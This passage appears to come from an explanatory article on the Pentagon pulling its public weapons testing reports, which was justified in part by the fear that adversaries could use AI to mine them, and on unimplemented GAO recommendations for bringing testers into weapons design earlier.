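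Outsiders can also see less, because the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website by 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the staff cuts as a way to save money. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the stated reason for removing the reports was that enemies could use AI to exploit them. That is plausible, since a model can search decades of reports for recurring weaknesses in minutes. But foreign governments have presumably kept copies of the old reports, so removing them mainly affects the public. Withholding future reports would hide more from an enemy, and would also hide the yearly count of systems that pass their survivability tests.

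Militaries can deploy systems faster without testing them less. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a weapon, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users for feedback. Testers could then find faults while engineers are still working on the design. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter.
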